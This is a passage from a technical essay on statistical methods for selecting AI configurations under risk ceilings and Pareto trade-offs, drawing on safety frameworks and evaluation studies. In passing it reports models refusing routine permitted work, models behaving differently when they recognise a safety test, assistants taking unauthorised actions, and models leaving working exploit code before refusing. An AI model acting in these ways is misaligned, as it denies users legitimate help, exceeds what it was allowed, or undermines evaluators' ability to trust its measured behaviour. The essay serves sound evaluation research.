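F(i) = aᵢ tᵢ² / (2vᵢ),

and G(i) is the decay rate, from the normal formula given earlier, for i and B appearing in the wrong order of usefulness.

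Hunter and Pasupathy prove that the probability of a wrong selection decays at the slowest of the rates for four kinds of mistake. The five configurations include an example of each kind.

| Mistake | Example | Decay rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best configuration looks infeasible | B | F(B) |
| A feasible but less useful one overtakes it | A | G(A) |
| An infeasible but more useful one looks feasible | C | F(C) |
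| An infeasible and less useful one looks feasible and more useful | D, E | F(i) + G(i) |

D can replace B only if two errors occur together, so their decay rates add. With several ceilings, say one for cyber risk and one for biological risk, B could be wrongly rejected if it appeared to exceed either one, so the smaller of the two rates would apply. A configuration that truly exceeded both ceilings would have to appear to meet both to be selected, so those rates would add.

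Hunter and Pasupathy find the best division of trials as follows.

1. Leave out the danger that the best configuration looks infeasible, and find the shares that maximise the slowest of the other rates. At the optimum these other rates are all equal.
2. Check whether F for the best configuration is at least as large as that common rate. If it is, use these shares.
3. If it isn't, solve again with F for the best configuration equal to the others.

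In one example, the best candidate's share of the trials shrinks as it moves away from the limit, until the distance reaches about 1.29 standard deviations of a single trial. Beyond that, it is so easy to confirm that the candidate meets the limit that the shares stop changing.

In practice, the procedure runs in rounds and uses estimated shares, as SCORE does. The theory assumes that every trial produces a result for every measure, that the measures are independent, and that no candidate ties with the best or lies exactly on a limit.

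An earlier rule, OCBA-CO, counts only one obstacle for each inferior candidate, the one it is less likely to get past. Hunter and Pasupathy show how this can lower the decay rate, using an example with two candidates where one is both infeasible and worse than the other. As they made the best candidate's main score noisier, OCBA-CO kept giving that candidate more trials, and the decay rate kept falling. The best division of trials instead used them to show that the rival was infeasible, and its decay rate stayed the same beyond a certain noise level.

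### A ceiling of 0.13

If a configuration's true risk is p and the ceiling is c, the observed risk falls on the correct side with 95 percent probability after about

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (c − p)²

runs. The distance enters as a square, so the differences between configurations are very large.

| Configuration | True risk | Distance from 0.13 | Risk runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.08 below | 20 |
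| B | 0.12 | 0.01 below | 2,860 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.12 above | 35 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.02 above | 860 |
| E | 0.40 | 0.27 above | 9 |

(The normal approximation is rough for the small numbers. With 20 runs, A's exact chance of landing under the ceiling is 92 percent.)

With 200 runs per measure, B appears to be over the ceiling about a third of the time. D wrongly entered the Pareto set in 35 percent of evaluations of this size, but it takes B's place under the ceiling only about 4 percent of the time, because it must look both safe enough and more useful than B. The ceiling changes the main source of error but barely changes the overall chance of a wrong answer, which is 36 percent for the Pareto set and about 37 percent with the ceiling.

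The best division of trials changes much more. For the Pareto set, B and D each got about 46 percent. Applying the formulas above, and assuming that each trial gives one result on each measure, B gets 88 percent, D 9 percent, and A, C and E less than 3 percent between them. Most of the runs that had gone into comparing B with D now go into comparing B with a fixed number. Even so, the slowest decay rate is only 0.00042 per pair of runs, against 0.00076 for the Pareto set, so with enough runs the ceiling is the harder problem. (At small budgets these shares are a poor guide, as before. With 1,000 pairs, E would get three.)

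Testing risk and usefulness separately works better with a risk ceiling, because B needs 2,860 risk runs but far fewer usefulness runs. About 90 usefulness runs each are enough to show that B is more useful than A. At the AI Security Institute's average of $10 per hacking attempt, B's risk runs would cost about $29,000, somewhat more than the roughly $24,000 it took to keep D out of the Pareto set at similar prices.

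A ceiling removes the need to compare B with D only when D's risk exceeds it. With a ceiling of 0.20, the answer is still B, and 45 risk runs are enough to show that B is permitted. But D is now permitted too, so the evaluator must show that B is more useful than D, which takes about 810 usefulness runs on each. The best allocation again gives B and D roughly 43 percent of the runs each.

So far a configuration passes if its observed risk is below 0.13, so one with a true risk of exactly 0.13 would pass half the time. A regulator might be stricter and require, for example, that a configuration at the ceiling pass no more than 5 percent of the time. To still pass with 95 percent probability, B would then need about 11,800 risk runs and A about 130. A developer with a configuration like B might do better to spend the money on a stronger safeguard than on more runs.

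### The Pareto set below the ceiling

A ceiling can also be the first step instead of the whole decision. The evaluator removes configurations whose risk exceeds the ceiling and reports the Pareto set of the rest, here A and B, so that the choice between 5 and 12 percent risk stays visible. This answers the objection that a ceiling disregards differences below it, though someone still has to choose the ceiling's value. I think this Pareto set is a better target than one based on the ceiling alone whenever risk below the ceiling still matters.

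Kone and colleagues designed e-cAPE, a fixed-confidence procedure for this target. It sorts the candidates into those to keep, those that a feasible candidate dominates, and those that are infeasible, which also gives a reason for every rejection. D and E are both infeasible and dominated by B, so either reason is correct for them.

1. Run every configuration once.
2. Find the configurations that look feasible and, among them, those that no other dominates. These form the provisional set.
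3. Compute confidence ranges for each configuration's distance from the ceiling and for its margins over the others.
4. Stop if the data firmly support every classification. Each member of the provisional set must be clearly feasible and clearly undominated by the other members. Each configuration outside it must be either clearly infeasible or clearly dominated by one that the data haven't ruled out as infeasible.
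5. Otherwise, take the configuration with the weakest evidence, starting with those outside the provisional set. Run it once more, along with the rival that comes closest to dominating it, and return to step 2.

The obvious alternative, finding all the feasible configurations before comparing them, can waste a lot of effort on a configuration that is close to the ceiling but clearly worse than another. The table shows the effort for each configuration as the inverse square of the margin that e-cAPE has to resolve.

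| Configuration | Distance from ceiling | Classification gap | Cheapest correct verdict | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.08 | 0.07 | keep | 204 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.03 | keep | 10,000 |
| C | 0.12 | none | infeasible | 69 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.03 | dominated by B | 1,111 |
| E | 0.27 | 0.02 | infeasible | 14 |

A configuration must pass both the feasibility and dominance tests to be kept, so the effort needed depends on its smaller margin. Failing either test is enough to reject it, and the effort then depends on the larger margin. Testing feasibility first would raise the effort for D from 1,111 to 2,500. If D's risk were 0.131, it would take about 8,300 to show that B dominates it and a million to show that it is over the ceiling. Checking dominance first would waste effort on E, which is 27 points over the ceiling but trails B by only 2 points on usefulness.

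B alone accounts for 88 percent of the effort in the table, and no ordering of the tests can avoid that. Kone and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected number of trials by the same argument as for ordinary Pareto sets. For the five configurations, T* rises from about 1,300 pairs without a ceiling to roughly 2,500 with one. A procedure with a 95 percent guarantee would then need at least 6,600 pairs on average, up from 3,500.

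When the procedure must also give reasons, the lower limit on the number of samples needed for very small error probabilities depends on the correct sorting that is easiest to verify. A configuration that is both infeasible and dominated can be correctly rejected for either reason, so n such configurations allow 2ⁿ correct sortings, four in this example. The e-cAPE algorithm avoids checking them one by one. On some families of problems, the proven upper limit on the number of samples it needs matches the lower limit apart from constants and slowly growing terms, but the constants differ by a factor of hundreds.

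Kone and colleagues tested e-cAPE on simulations built from two clinical trials, running each simulation 500 times with a permitted error of 10 percent. The first trial compared four doses of the arthritis drug secukinumab and a placebo, with minimum levels for effectiveness and non-toxicity. The 75 mg dose was close to the feasibility boundary and worse than the 150 mg dose, which met both requirements. The two-stage method used many samples to determine whether 75 mg was feasible, whereas e-cAPE could reject it as dominated. The second simulation used the Covid-19 vaccine strategies again, with an added minimum antibody level.

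On both problems, e-cAPE needed fewer samples than either the two-stage method or a procedure that eliminates candidates in rounds. Equal sampling needed so many samples on the vaccine problem that it was left out of the comparison. The experiments used narrower confidence ranges than the proofs allow, as is common in this literature, and produced very few errors.

### Screening after the runs are finished

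An evaluator may already have the data and only want to know which configurations are still candidates. *One-Shot Screening of Simulated Systems for Acceptability* (Zhao and Eckman, 2026) gives a general method for this. The user defines "acceptable", for example as being the most useful configuration under a risk ceiling or as being in the Pareto set. The method builds a range of plausible scores for each configuration and keeps every configuration that would be acceptable for at least one combination of scores within those ranges.

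If the ranges contain all the true scores, then the true scores are one of the combinations the method considers, so it can't discard a configuration that is truly acceptable. If the ranges have a 95 percent chance of containing all the true scores, the method therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of keeping every acceptable configuration. Zhao and Eckman also give a version with a weaker guarantee, that each acceptable configuration separately has a 95 percent chance of being kept.

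With a risk ceiling, the screening takes three steps.

1. Discard any configuration whose lowest plausible risk is above the ceiling.
2. Among configurations whose highest plausible risk is within the ceiling, find the largest lower limit on usefulness.
3. Discard any configuration whose highest plausible usefulness is below that limit.

Suppose 200 runs per measure return exactly the true scores. Sharing the 5 percent error among five configurations and two measures makes each range extend about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate. C's risk is then between 0.164 and 0.336 and E's is between 0.303 and 0.497. Both ranges are entirely above the limit, so C and E are ruled out, while A, B and D stay. If "acceptable" instead means belonging to the Pareto set, none of the five can be ruled out with the same data. Even E stays, because its highest plausible usefulness is above C's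 lowest.

Zhao and Eckman found a similar pattern when they simulated 1,001 ways to arrange waiting space in a queueing network, with 50 trials of each. Their main method kept about 54 arrangements when the goal was the lowest idle time with average waits of no more than 7.5 time units, and about 740 when the goal was the Pareto set, which had 72 members. It kept the whole required set in all 1,000 repetitions of both tests, so the 95 percent guarantee is conservative. An alternative method based on resampling the data kept only 12 arrangements under the constraint, but it discarded the best one in more than 900 of the 1,000 repetitions.

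For dangerous capabilities, this guarantee guards against the wrong error. It prevents a good configuration from being discarded, but it also keeps D, which is over the ceiling, for as long as D might be under it. That is reasonable when choosing configurations to test further, but before deploying one, the evaluator should require its highest plausible risk to be under the ceiling. After 200 runs only A meets that standard, and B would need about 8,300 risk runs to meet it.

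Zhao and Eckman leave the combination of Pareto optimality with constraints to future work.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In these frameworks, "threshold" usually means a level of capability at which a model requires safeguards. A risk ceiling, as used here, limits the risk of the whole configuration, including its safeguards.

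Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold may not be deployed until its risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same requirement applies during development. The requirement acts as a ceiling on the risk that remains after safeguards, but "sufficiently minimized" doesn't set a numerical limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

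Developers can also change the risk limit. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium risk", but then updated its policy so that it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards instead of ruling the model out. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) had reported that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. Safeguards like this lower a configuration's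 risk but make it more expensive or less useful, so a company that sets a ceiling on risk still faces trade-offs in choosing how to stay under it.

Anthropic has moved from setting a limit on risk towards explicitly weighing risks against benefits. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy set out the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy still lists capability or usage thresholds and recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It does promise regular risk reports,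 each with a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks.

The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Any exclusion raises this substitution problem, because the total risk depends on what people use instead. Anthropic keeps some conditional limits. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems already pose, the board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

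So OpenAI's framework mostly uses ceilings, with an exception for competition, and Anthropic's mostly uses trade-offs, with ceilings that apply in certain circumstances. The terms quoted here from the two frameworks don't include a figure that an evaluator could use instead of 0.13. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed. When Anthropic (2026) judged in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it added that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like".

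Constrained selection requires a numerical ceiling on risk. An evaluator without one could report the best configuration for every possible ceiling: A from 0.05 up to 0.12, B from 0.12 up to 0.25, and C from 0.25 up. But that list is the Pareto set, and producing it reliably again requires comparing B and D.

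## Where AI evaluations break the procedures' assumptions

The run counts for B and D, like the guarantees in earlier sections, assume that each run is an independent draw and that the long-run average of the draws is the score the evaluator wants to know. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, explicitly assume that tasks arrive independently from one unknown distribution. They choose among combinations of system prompt, safety guardrail and sampling settings by having a judge compare pairs of answers. (The judge gives a single preference, so danger is not scored separately.) Tests of AI systems break the assumptions about runs in several ways, and adding more runs does not reduce some of the resulting errors.

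### When no harmful run succeeds

A well-protected configuration may never succeed at a hazardous task during testing. If its true risk is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 20 clean runs, the risk could therefore still be as high as 14 percent, and after 200 it could be as high as 1.5 percent. Lowering this limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 clean runs. The percentages that Saebo and colleagues published are consistent with a total of 162 risky requests with checkable answers, so the five closed models with a threat score of zero could have true rates of up to 1.8 percent on similar requests.

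Two configurations can also appear tied at zero risk when their true risks differ. Suppose one has a true risk of 0.1 percent and the other 0.5 percent. There is a 38 percent chance that both show zero risk in 162 runs each. Ordinary dominance then eliminates the less useful one, even if it is five times safer. Ranking their risks correctly 95 percent of the time would take roughly 1,000 runs of each.

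An estimated variance of zero can also end testing too soon. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes running a system until its 95 percent confidence interval is narrower than a target or the token budget runs out. With no successes, the usual normal-approximation interval has zero width, so testing would stop at the minimum sample. Ortin instead uses the Wilson interval, which extends from zero to 3.84/(n + 3.84) after n runs without a success. This interval is still 16 percentage points wide after 20 such runs, and narrowing it to 2 points takes 189. Checking the width after every run lowers the actual confidence somewhat below 95 percent, but this is a much smaller problem than stopping after 20 runs.

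### When testers try harder with some configurations

A risk score depends partly on the tester's skill, patience and computing budget, although the procedures treat it as a property of the configuration alone. Even with the system prompt and filters fixed at deployment, attackers choose what to type and how many attempts to make.

Suppose the testers run D's hazardous tasks with a low token limit, which cuts its measured risk from 0.15 to 0.11. They also try several agent programs on its legitimate tasks and keep the best, which raises its measured usefulness from 0.58 to 0.63. D now dominates B (risk 0.12, usefulness 0.62), reversing their original order. More runs under the same conditions would only make the evaluator more confident in the reversed order.

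The AI Security Institute found that models solved some tasks only after a fivefold increase in the token limit, which shows how much effort can matter. Saebo and colleagues instead varied how much help the attacker starts with, asking two open-weight models for working exploits with and without a working demonstration of the flaw. On 24 tasks where the demonstration gave an attacker strong but incomplete control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded 14 times without it and MiMo V2.6 Pro 11 times. With it, they succeeded 17 and 18 times. On 27 tasks where the demonstration was already close to a finished attack, MiMo led 21 to 15 without it, and both models succeeded 26 times with it. The reversal on the first set could easily be due to chance, but the second set shows that a larger gap in danger can disappear when the attacker starts with more help.

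The wording of a request can affect either measure. The sentences of context that made GPT-5.6 Terra refuse fewer risky requests made Claude Opus 5.5 accept fewer safe ones. Its acceptance rate fell from 53.4 percent to between 37.0 and 50.7 percent, depending on the context, while it still refused every risky request.

Testing every configuration with the same methods and budgets partly fixes this. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) ran six of its ten models in both the maker's own agent program and a common one, so that readers could separate the model's effect from the program's. An evaluator could also take each configuration's highest risk score over several attack methods, since a real attacker would use the most effective one. The evaluator should confirm that maximum with fresh runs, because it tends to overstate the risk. If B's true risk is 0.12 under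 each of four methods, the highest of the four observed rates averages about 0.144 with 200 runs per method.

### Shared items and shared graders

Hazardous tasks are expensive to write, so evaluators reuse them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, used 176 harmful agent tasks that were variants of only 44 basic ones. Wintermute and colleagues ran each of 46 hazardous biology tasks three times. If k runs on the same item have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

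1 + (k − 1)ρ

times what it would be for the same number of independent runs. With Miller's proportions, ρ is one third, and the 138 runs are worth about 83 independent ones. If the three runs always agree, as they might when a filter reacts to the wording of the prompt, they are worth 46. The upper limit after no successes then rises from about 2 percent to more than 6.

Tasks can be related even when their wording differs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests office assistants on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks built from 47 templates, and computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. Judging by two of the published intervals for differences between models, the 201 tasks carry about as much information as 110 to 150 independent ones.

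Sharing items *between* configurations has the opposite effect, because an unusually hard batch lowers every configuration's score and cancels out of the comparison. If B's and D's results on the same items have a correlation of 0.5, about 535 items would be enough, instead of the 1,070 runs calculated earlier. An adaptive procedure can lose this benefit by giving B and D different items. It can also introduce a bias if the later items are harder, since the configurations with the most runs will have been tested on more of them. The remedy is to give every configuration the items in the same random order and to resample whole items or templates when computing uncertainty.

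Graders are harder to fix. Zeng and colleagues compared an automatic safety grader with human labels on 513 answers. The grader caught 175 of the 195 answers that people called unsafe, and wrongly flagged 30 of the 318 that people called safe. If those error rates applied to the risk runs here, a true risk of p would appear as

0.094 + 0.803p.

A's risk of 0.05 would appear as 0.13, and B's risk of 0.12 as 0.19. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink by a fifth and the noise grows, so ranking B and D on risk would take more than twice as many runs. An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve this formula for p to remove the distortion.

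That correction fails if the grader makes different errors on different configurations. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) used two language models to grade the same answers. Across systems and benchmarks, the two graders' refusal rates on benign prompts had a correlation of 0.990, but their harmful-answer rates had a correlation of only 0.356. On a hate-speech benchmark, one grader gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful-answer rate of 0.11 percent and the other gave it 1.12 percent. The published margin of error for the 0.11 percent figure is 0.02 percentage points, because it reflects the number of prompts and leaves out the choice of grader. The human check doesn't settle which grader is better, because it reports agreement with one grader in 47 of 50 disputed cases and with the other in 41, which is impossible if the graders disagreed in all 50.

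People should therefore label a random sample of answers from every configuration, so that the evaluator can correct each one separately.

### Scores that measure something else

A usefulness test may contain problems that a model saw in training. If D's model had memorised the answers to a tenth of the problems, D would score 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42, or about 0.62. This would erase B's 4-point lead and put D in the estimated Pareto set, even with unlimited runs. Tests that reject correct solutions cause a similar error when one system's style leads to more of these rejections. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, had lost its value for both reasons.

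Refusal rates are a poor substitute for risk scores. *RefusalBench* (2026) ranks models on biology prompts by Youden's J, the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J near zero, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of prompt. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

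An attempt that ends in a refusal can still do harm. Saebo and colleagues found 12 attempts, across two models, that ended in a refusal after the model had left working attack code or a working demonstration in the workspace. Eight of these were by Claude Opus 4.8, and counting them as successes would raise its threat score from 21.6 to about 26.5 percent. Evaluators also need a rule for runs that fail for technical reasons. In the biology study, 509 of 5,136 runs produced no usable result. Wintermute and colleagues count such runs as not blocked, which makes a configuration look both riskier and more useful than if those runs were left out.

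Even with perfect grading, someone has to decide which requests are safe. In their main analysis, Saebo and colleagues class the two milder levels of flaw demonstration as safe, and DeepSeek has higher safe utility than Claude Opus 5.5. If only the mildest level counts as safe, Opus leads by 66.2 to 63.1 percent on the same answers, and because its threat score is zero, it dominates DeepSeek.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), refusal across 52 prompts averaged 21.9 points lower when the model framed the prompt as a capability test than when it framed it as a safety test. Without the 21 most influential prompts, the difference falls to 4.6 points. A set of hazardous tasks that looks like a safety test could therefore understate risk in ordinary use.

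No allocation rule can correct an invalid score. Evaluators can write new items and keep them private, run known correct solutions through the tests, and check whether one configuration still dominates another under every defensible way of classifying the requests. They can also make hazardous and legitimate tasks look alike, which should reduce differences caused by test recognition but probably won't remove them.

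### Why chosen configurations look too good

Even with valid tests and independent runs, adaptive sampling biases the averages. For example, two identical configurations with a true usefulness of 0.5 might each get one run, with a second run only for a configuration that succeeds.

For either configuration, the first run fails half the time, and the average stays at 0. A quarter of the time it succeeds once and fails once, for an average of 0.5, and a quarter of the time it succeeds twice, for an average of 1. The expected average is

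½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375,

well below the true 0.5. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains the asymmetry. After good early luck, more runs pull the average back towards the truth, but after bad early luck the runs stop and the low average remains.

If the evaluator reports only the configuration with the higher average, the reported score is 0 with probability 4/16, 0.5 with probability 5/16 and 1 with probability 7/16, so its expected value is about 0.59. The sampling rule makes each configuration look worse than it is, but reporting only the higher average more than offsets this, so the reported score is too high on average.

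Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that this pattern is general. Sampling an option more often when it does well biases its average downwards. Stopping sooner when it does well, or picking it because it did well, biases the average upwards. For a fixed option with average m and number of runs N, the bias is

−Cov(m, N) / E[N].

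In the example this is −0.1875/1.5, or −0.125, which matches the drop from 0.5 to 0.375.

A configuration does well on risk when it has few harmful successes, so the biases have the opposite sign from those in usefulness scores. If a tester stops at the first harmful success, a configuration with a true risk of 0.12 will have an average observed risk of 0.29. A configuration picked because it looks safe will usually be more dangerous than reported.

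Selecting the configuration with the lowest estimated risk biases that estimate downward, even when every configuration gets the same number of runs. Suppose five settings of one filter all have a true risk of 0.12, and the evaluator makes 200 runs on each and picks the one that looks safest. Its estimated risk will average about 0.093. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for that setting will miss the true risk 12 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and when it misses, it will almost always be too low.

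The simplest fix is to test the chosen configurations again on new items and report only the new scores. The items should be new because the old ones may have happened to favor the configurations that won. In the main example, an evaluator could reserve 500 of the 2,000 runs for this. If A, B and C were chosen, each would get about 83 new runs per measure, and the standard error of B's risk would be 0.036 instead of 0.023. The estimate would be much less precise, so it may be better to retest only the configuration that somebody intends to deploy. If the evaluator uses the new scores to choose again, the bias returns, and the next choice needs its own fresh runs.

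Statistical corrections can save some of those runs. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies them for randomised experiments, including those with success-or-failure outcomes. It distinguishes the true score of the selected option, which a deployment decision needs, from the score of the truly best option.

### Whether published measurements support a frontier

Several recent studies place AI configurations on two measures that resemble risk and usefulness. None of the four in the table allocates runs adaptively.

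| Study | Configurations | Risk measure | Usefulness measure | Items per configuration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, OR-Bench results | 22 open-weight models | harmful answers | benign prompts not refused | 655 toxic, 80,359 benign |
| Wintermute and colleagues | 16 pairs of model and agent program | concealed hazards not refused | routine tasks not refused | 46 and 61, three runs each |
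| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 11 models | unauthorised actions | goals met | 201, one run each |
| Saebo and colleagues | 10 models | success on risky requests | success on safe requests | 162 and 239, one run each |

Al Hasan and Biswas draw a Pareto frontier for OR-Bench, a set of toxic prompts and benign prompts that look risky. Under ordinary dominance, the frontier from their full results contains two models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Mistral-7B refused 0.04 percent of benign prompts but answered 13.8 percent of toxic ones harmfully, while Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17 percent and gave no harmful answers. The intervals clearly support that contrast, at least under the main grader.

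They support the rest of the frontier less well. The paper reports a harmful-answer rate of 0.00 ± 0.00 for five models, though the upper limit for each is about 0.46 percent. It uses strict dominance, which keeps all five on the frontier, including Llama-2-7B, which refused more than 10 percent of benign prompts. Ordinary dominance keeps only Qwen-2.5-32B of the five because it treats their harmful-answer rates as tied, though the true rates may differ. DeepSeek-R1-32B is off the frontier under both definitions because Mistral's harmful-answer rate was 1.9 points lower, a difference of about one standard error.

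In the biology study, configurations refused 7 to 74 percent of routine tasks and 1 to 62 percent of tasks with a concealed hazard. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, and configurations that refused more hazardous tasks nearly always refused more legitimate work too. Few configurations can therefore dominate each other, and small deviations from this trend decide which do. The error bars show one standard error, so they cover the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. For two configurations that each refuse around half of the hazardous tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 10 percentage points if repeated runs always agree. The data can distinguish configurations with very high and very low refusal rates, but can't reliably order most of those with similar rates.

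In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the requests are harmless and the risk is that an assistant does something the user didn't authorise, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Four models are undominated:

| Model | Goals met (%) | Runs with unauthorised actions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5 | 12.4 |
| GLM-5 | 89.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6 | 5.5 |

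GLM-5 is in the set because it took unauthorised actions in 24 runs, one fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. One more such run would tie them and remove GLM-5 from the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which met 92.0 percent of goals and took unauthorised actions in 12.4 percent of runs, is in the set under strict dominance but not under ordinary dominance. The intervals do establish larger differences. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met almost the same share of goals, but DeepSeek's rate of unauthorised actions was 16.4 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from 8.9 to 24.8. The goal rates are inflated because 45 of the 201 tasks are ambiguous requests with no goal to check, and these count as met whatever the assistant does.

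The same study tested safeguard settings on 115 tasks. Requiring confirmation before an action cut unauthorised actions by 52 to 71 percent for three models, but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. Each of these models therefore gives two configurations, with and without the safeguard, and neither dominates the other. Showing a preview of each change lowered the share of goals met by less, but its reduction in unauthorised actions was statistically significant for only one model.

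The results of Saebo and colleagues clearly separate the three open-weight models from the five models that refused every risky request. The largest differences among the three are 4 points on threat and 6 on safe utility. If the results were independent, the standard errors of those differences would be about 5 and 4 points, so one completion per request is not enough to determine which of the three belong to the Pareto set.

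Whether risk and usefulness trade off depends on the test. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing benign prompts and answering harmful ones. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) ran 12 models through 224 agent episodes each and found that the models that attacks defeated less often tended to complete more of their tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between attack success and task completion. A Pareto set drawn from such results would probably be small.

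Zeng and colleagues directly tested how stable a frontier was, though its objectives were safety and reasoning length rather than risk and usefulness. They compared six versions of one model on 400 harmful prompts, resampled the results 10,000 times and recomputed the frontier each time. Only 30.8 percent of resamples reproduced the published frontier exactly. The versions on the published frontier usually stayed on it, but others near the boundary sometimes joined them. Any evaluator with item-level results can run this check in minutes to show readers which configurations are reliably on the frontier.

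### A probability of Pareto improvement

In *ParetoSaddler*, Qian, Park and colleagues (2026) attach a probability to each comparison instead of drawing one frontier. They improve an agent's *harness* (the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed model) and measure task quality and cost, but not safety. They run each new version and the version it came from three times on each of three tasks.

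1. For each version and task, draw three random weights that add up to 1 (from a uniform Dirichlet distribution) and use them to average the three runs. Each run's quality and cost get the same weight, which preserves any correlation between them.
2. Average over the tasks and compare the two versions.
3. Count the draw as support if the new version is better on one measure and hasn't lost more than a permitted amount on the other.
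4. Repeat 10,000 times, and continue with the new version if at least 70 percent of the draws support it.

This technique is called the Bayesian bootstrap. The published experiments allowed quality to fall by up to 10 points if cost fell, and allowed any increase in cost if quality improved. The 70 percent therefore measures support for an improvement in either quality or cost. Setting both permitted losses to zero would make it an estimated probability that the new version dominates the old one.

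On one benchmark, a simple comparison of averages would have approved 14 of 17 new versions, while the bootstrap approved 12. A complete search using the bootstrap reached 81.4 percent quality at $1.01 per task, compared with 76.5 percent at $1.15 for a search using averages. The published spreads come from repeating the final test, so they don't show how much luck affected each search. But Qian and colleagues also reported scores on tasks from fields the search had never used, which avoids the selection bias described above.

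The method needs changes before anyone applies it to pass-or-fail risk tests. Suppose two versions have three runs each on a single task. If one version succeeds twice and the other once, the method gives 83 percent support for a real improvement. If one succeeds once and the other never does, support rises to 100 percent, because every weighted average of three zeros is zero. Two identical versions with a success rate of one half would pass the 70 percent threshold about a third of the time. Larger batches and graded scores reduce this problem, but a configuration with no harmful successes in its runs would still have a risk of exactly zero in every draw. The bootstrap also reweights runs within each task but keeps the set of tasks fixed, so it understates uncertainty about new tasks.

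Drawing random weights for whole items and adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count would address both problems. With 200 separate items per measure and observed rates equal to the true ones, B would have about a 64 percent probability of dominating D, and C would have a probability above 99 percent of dominating E. At a threshold of 70 percent, the evaluator would drop E and keep D for more testing.
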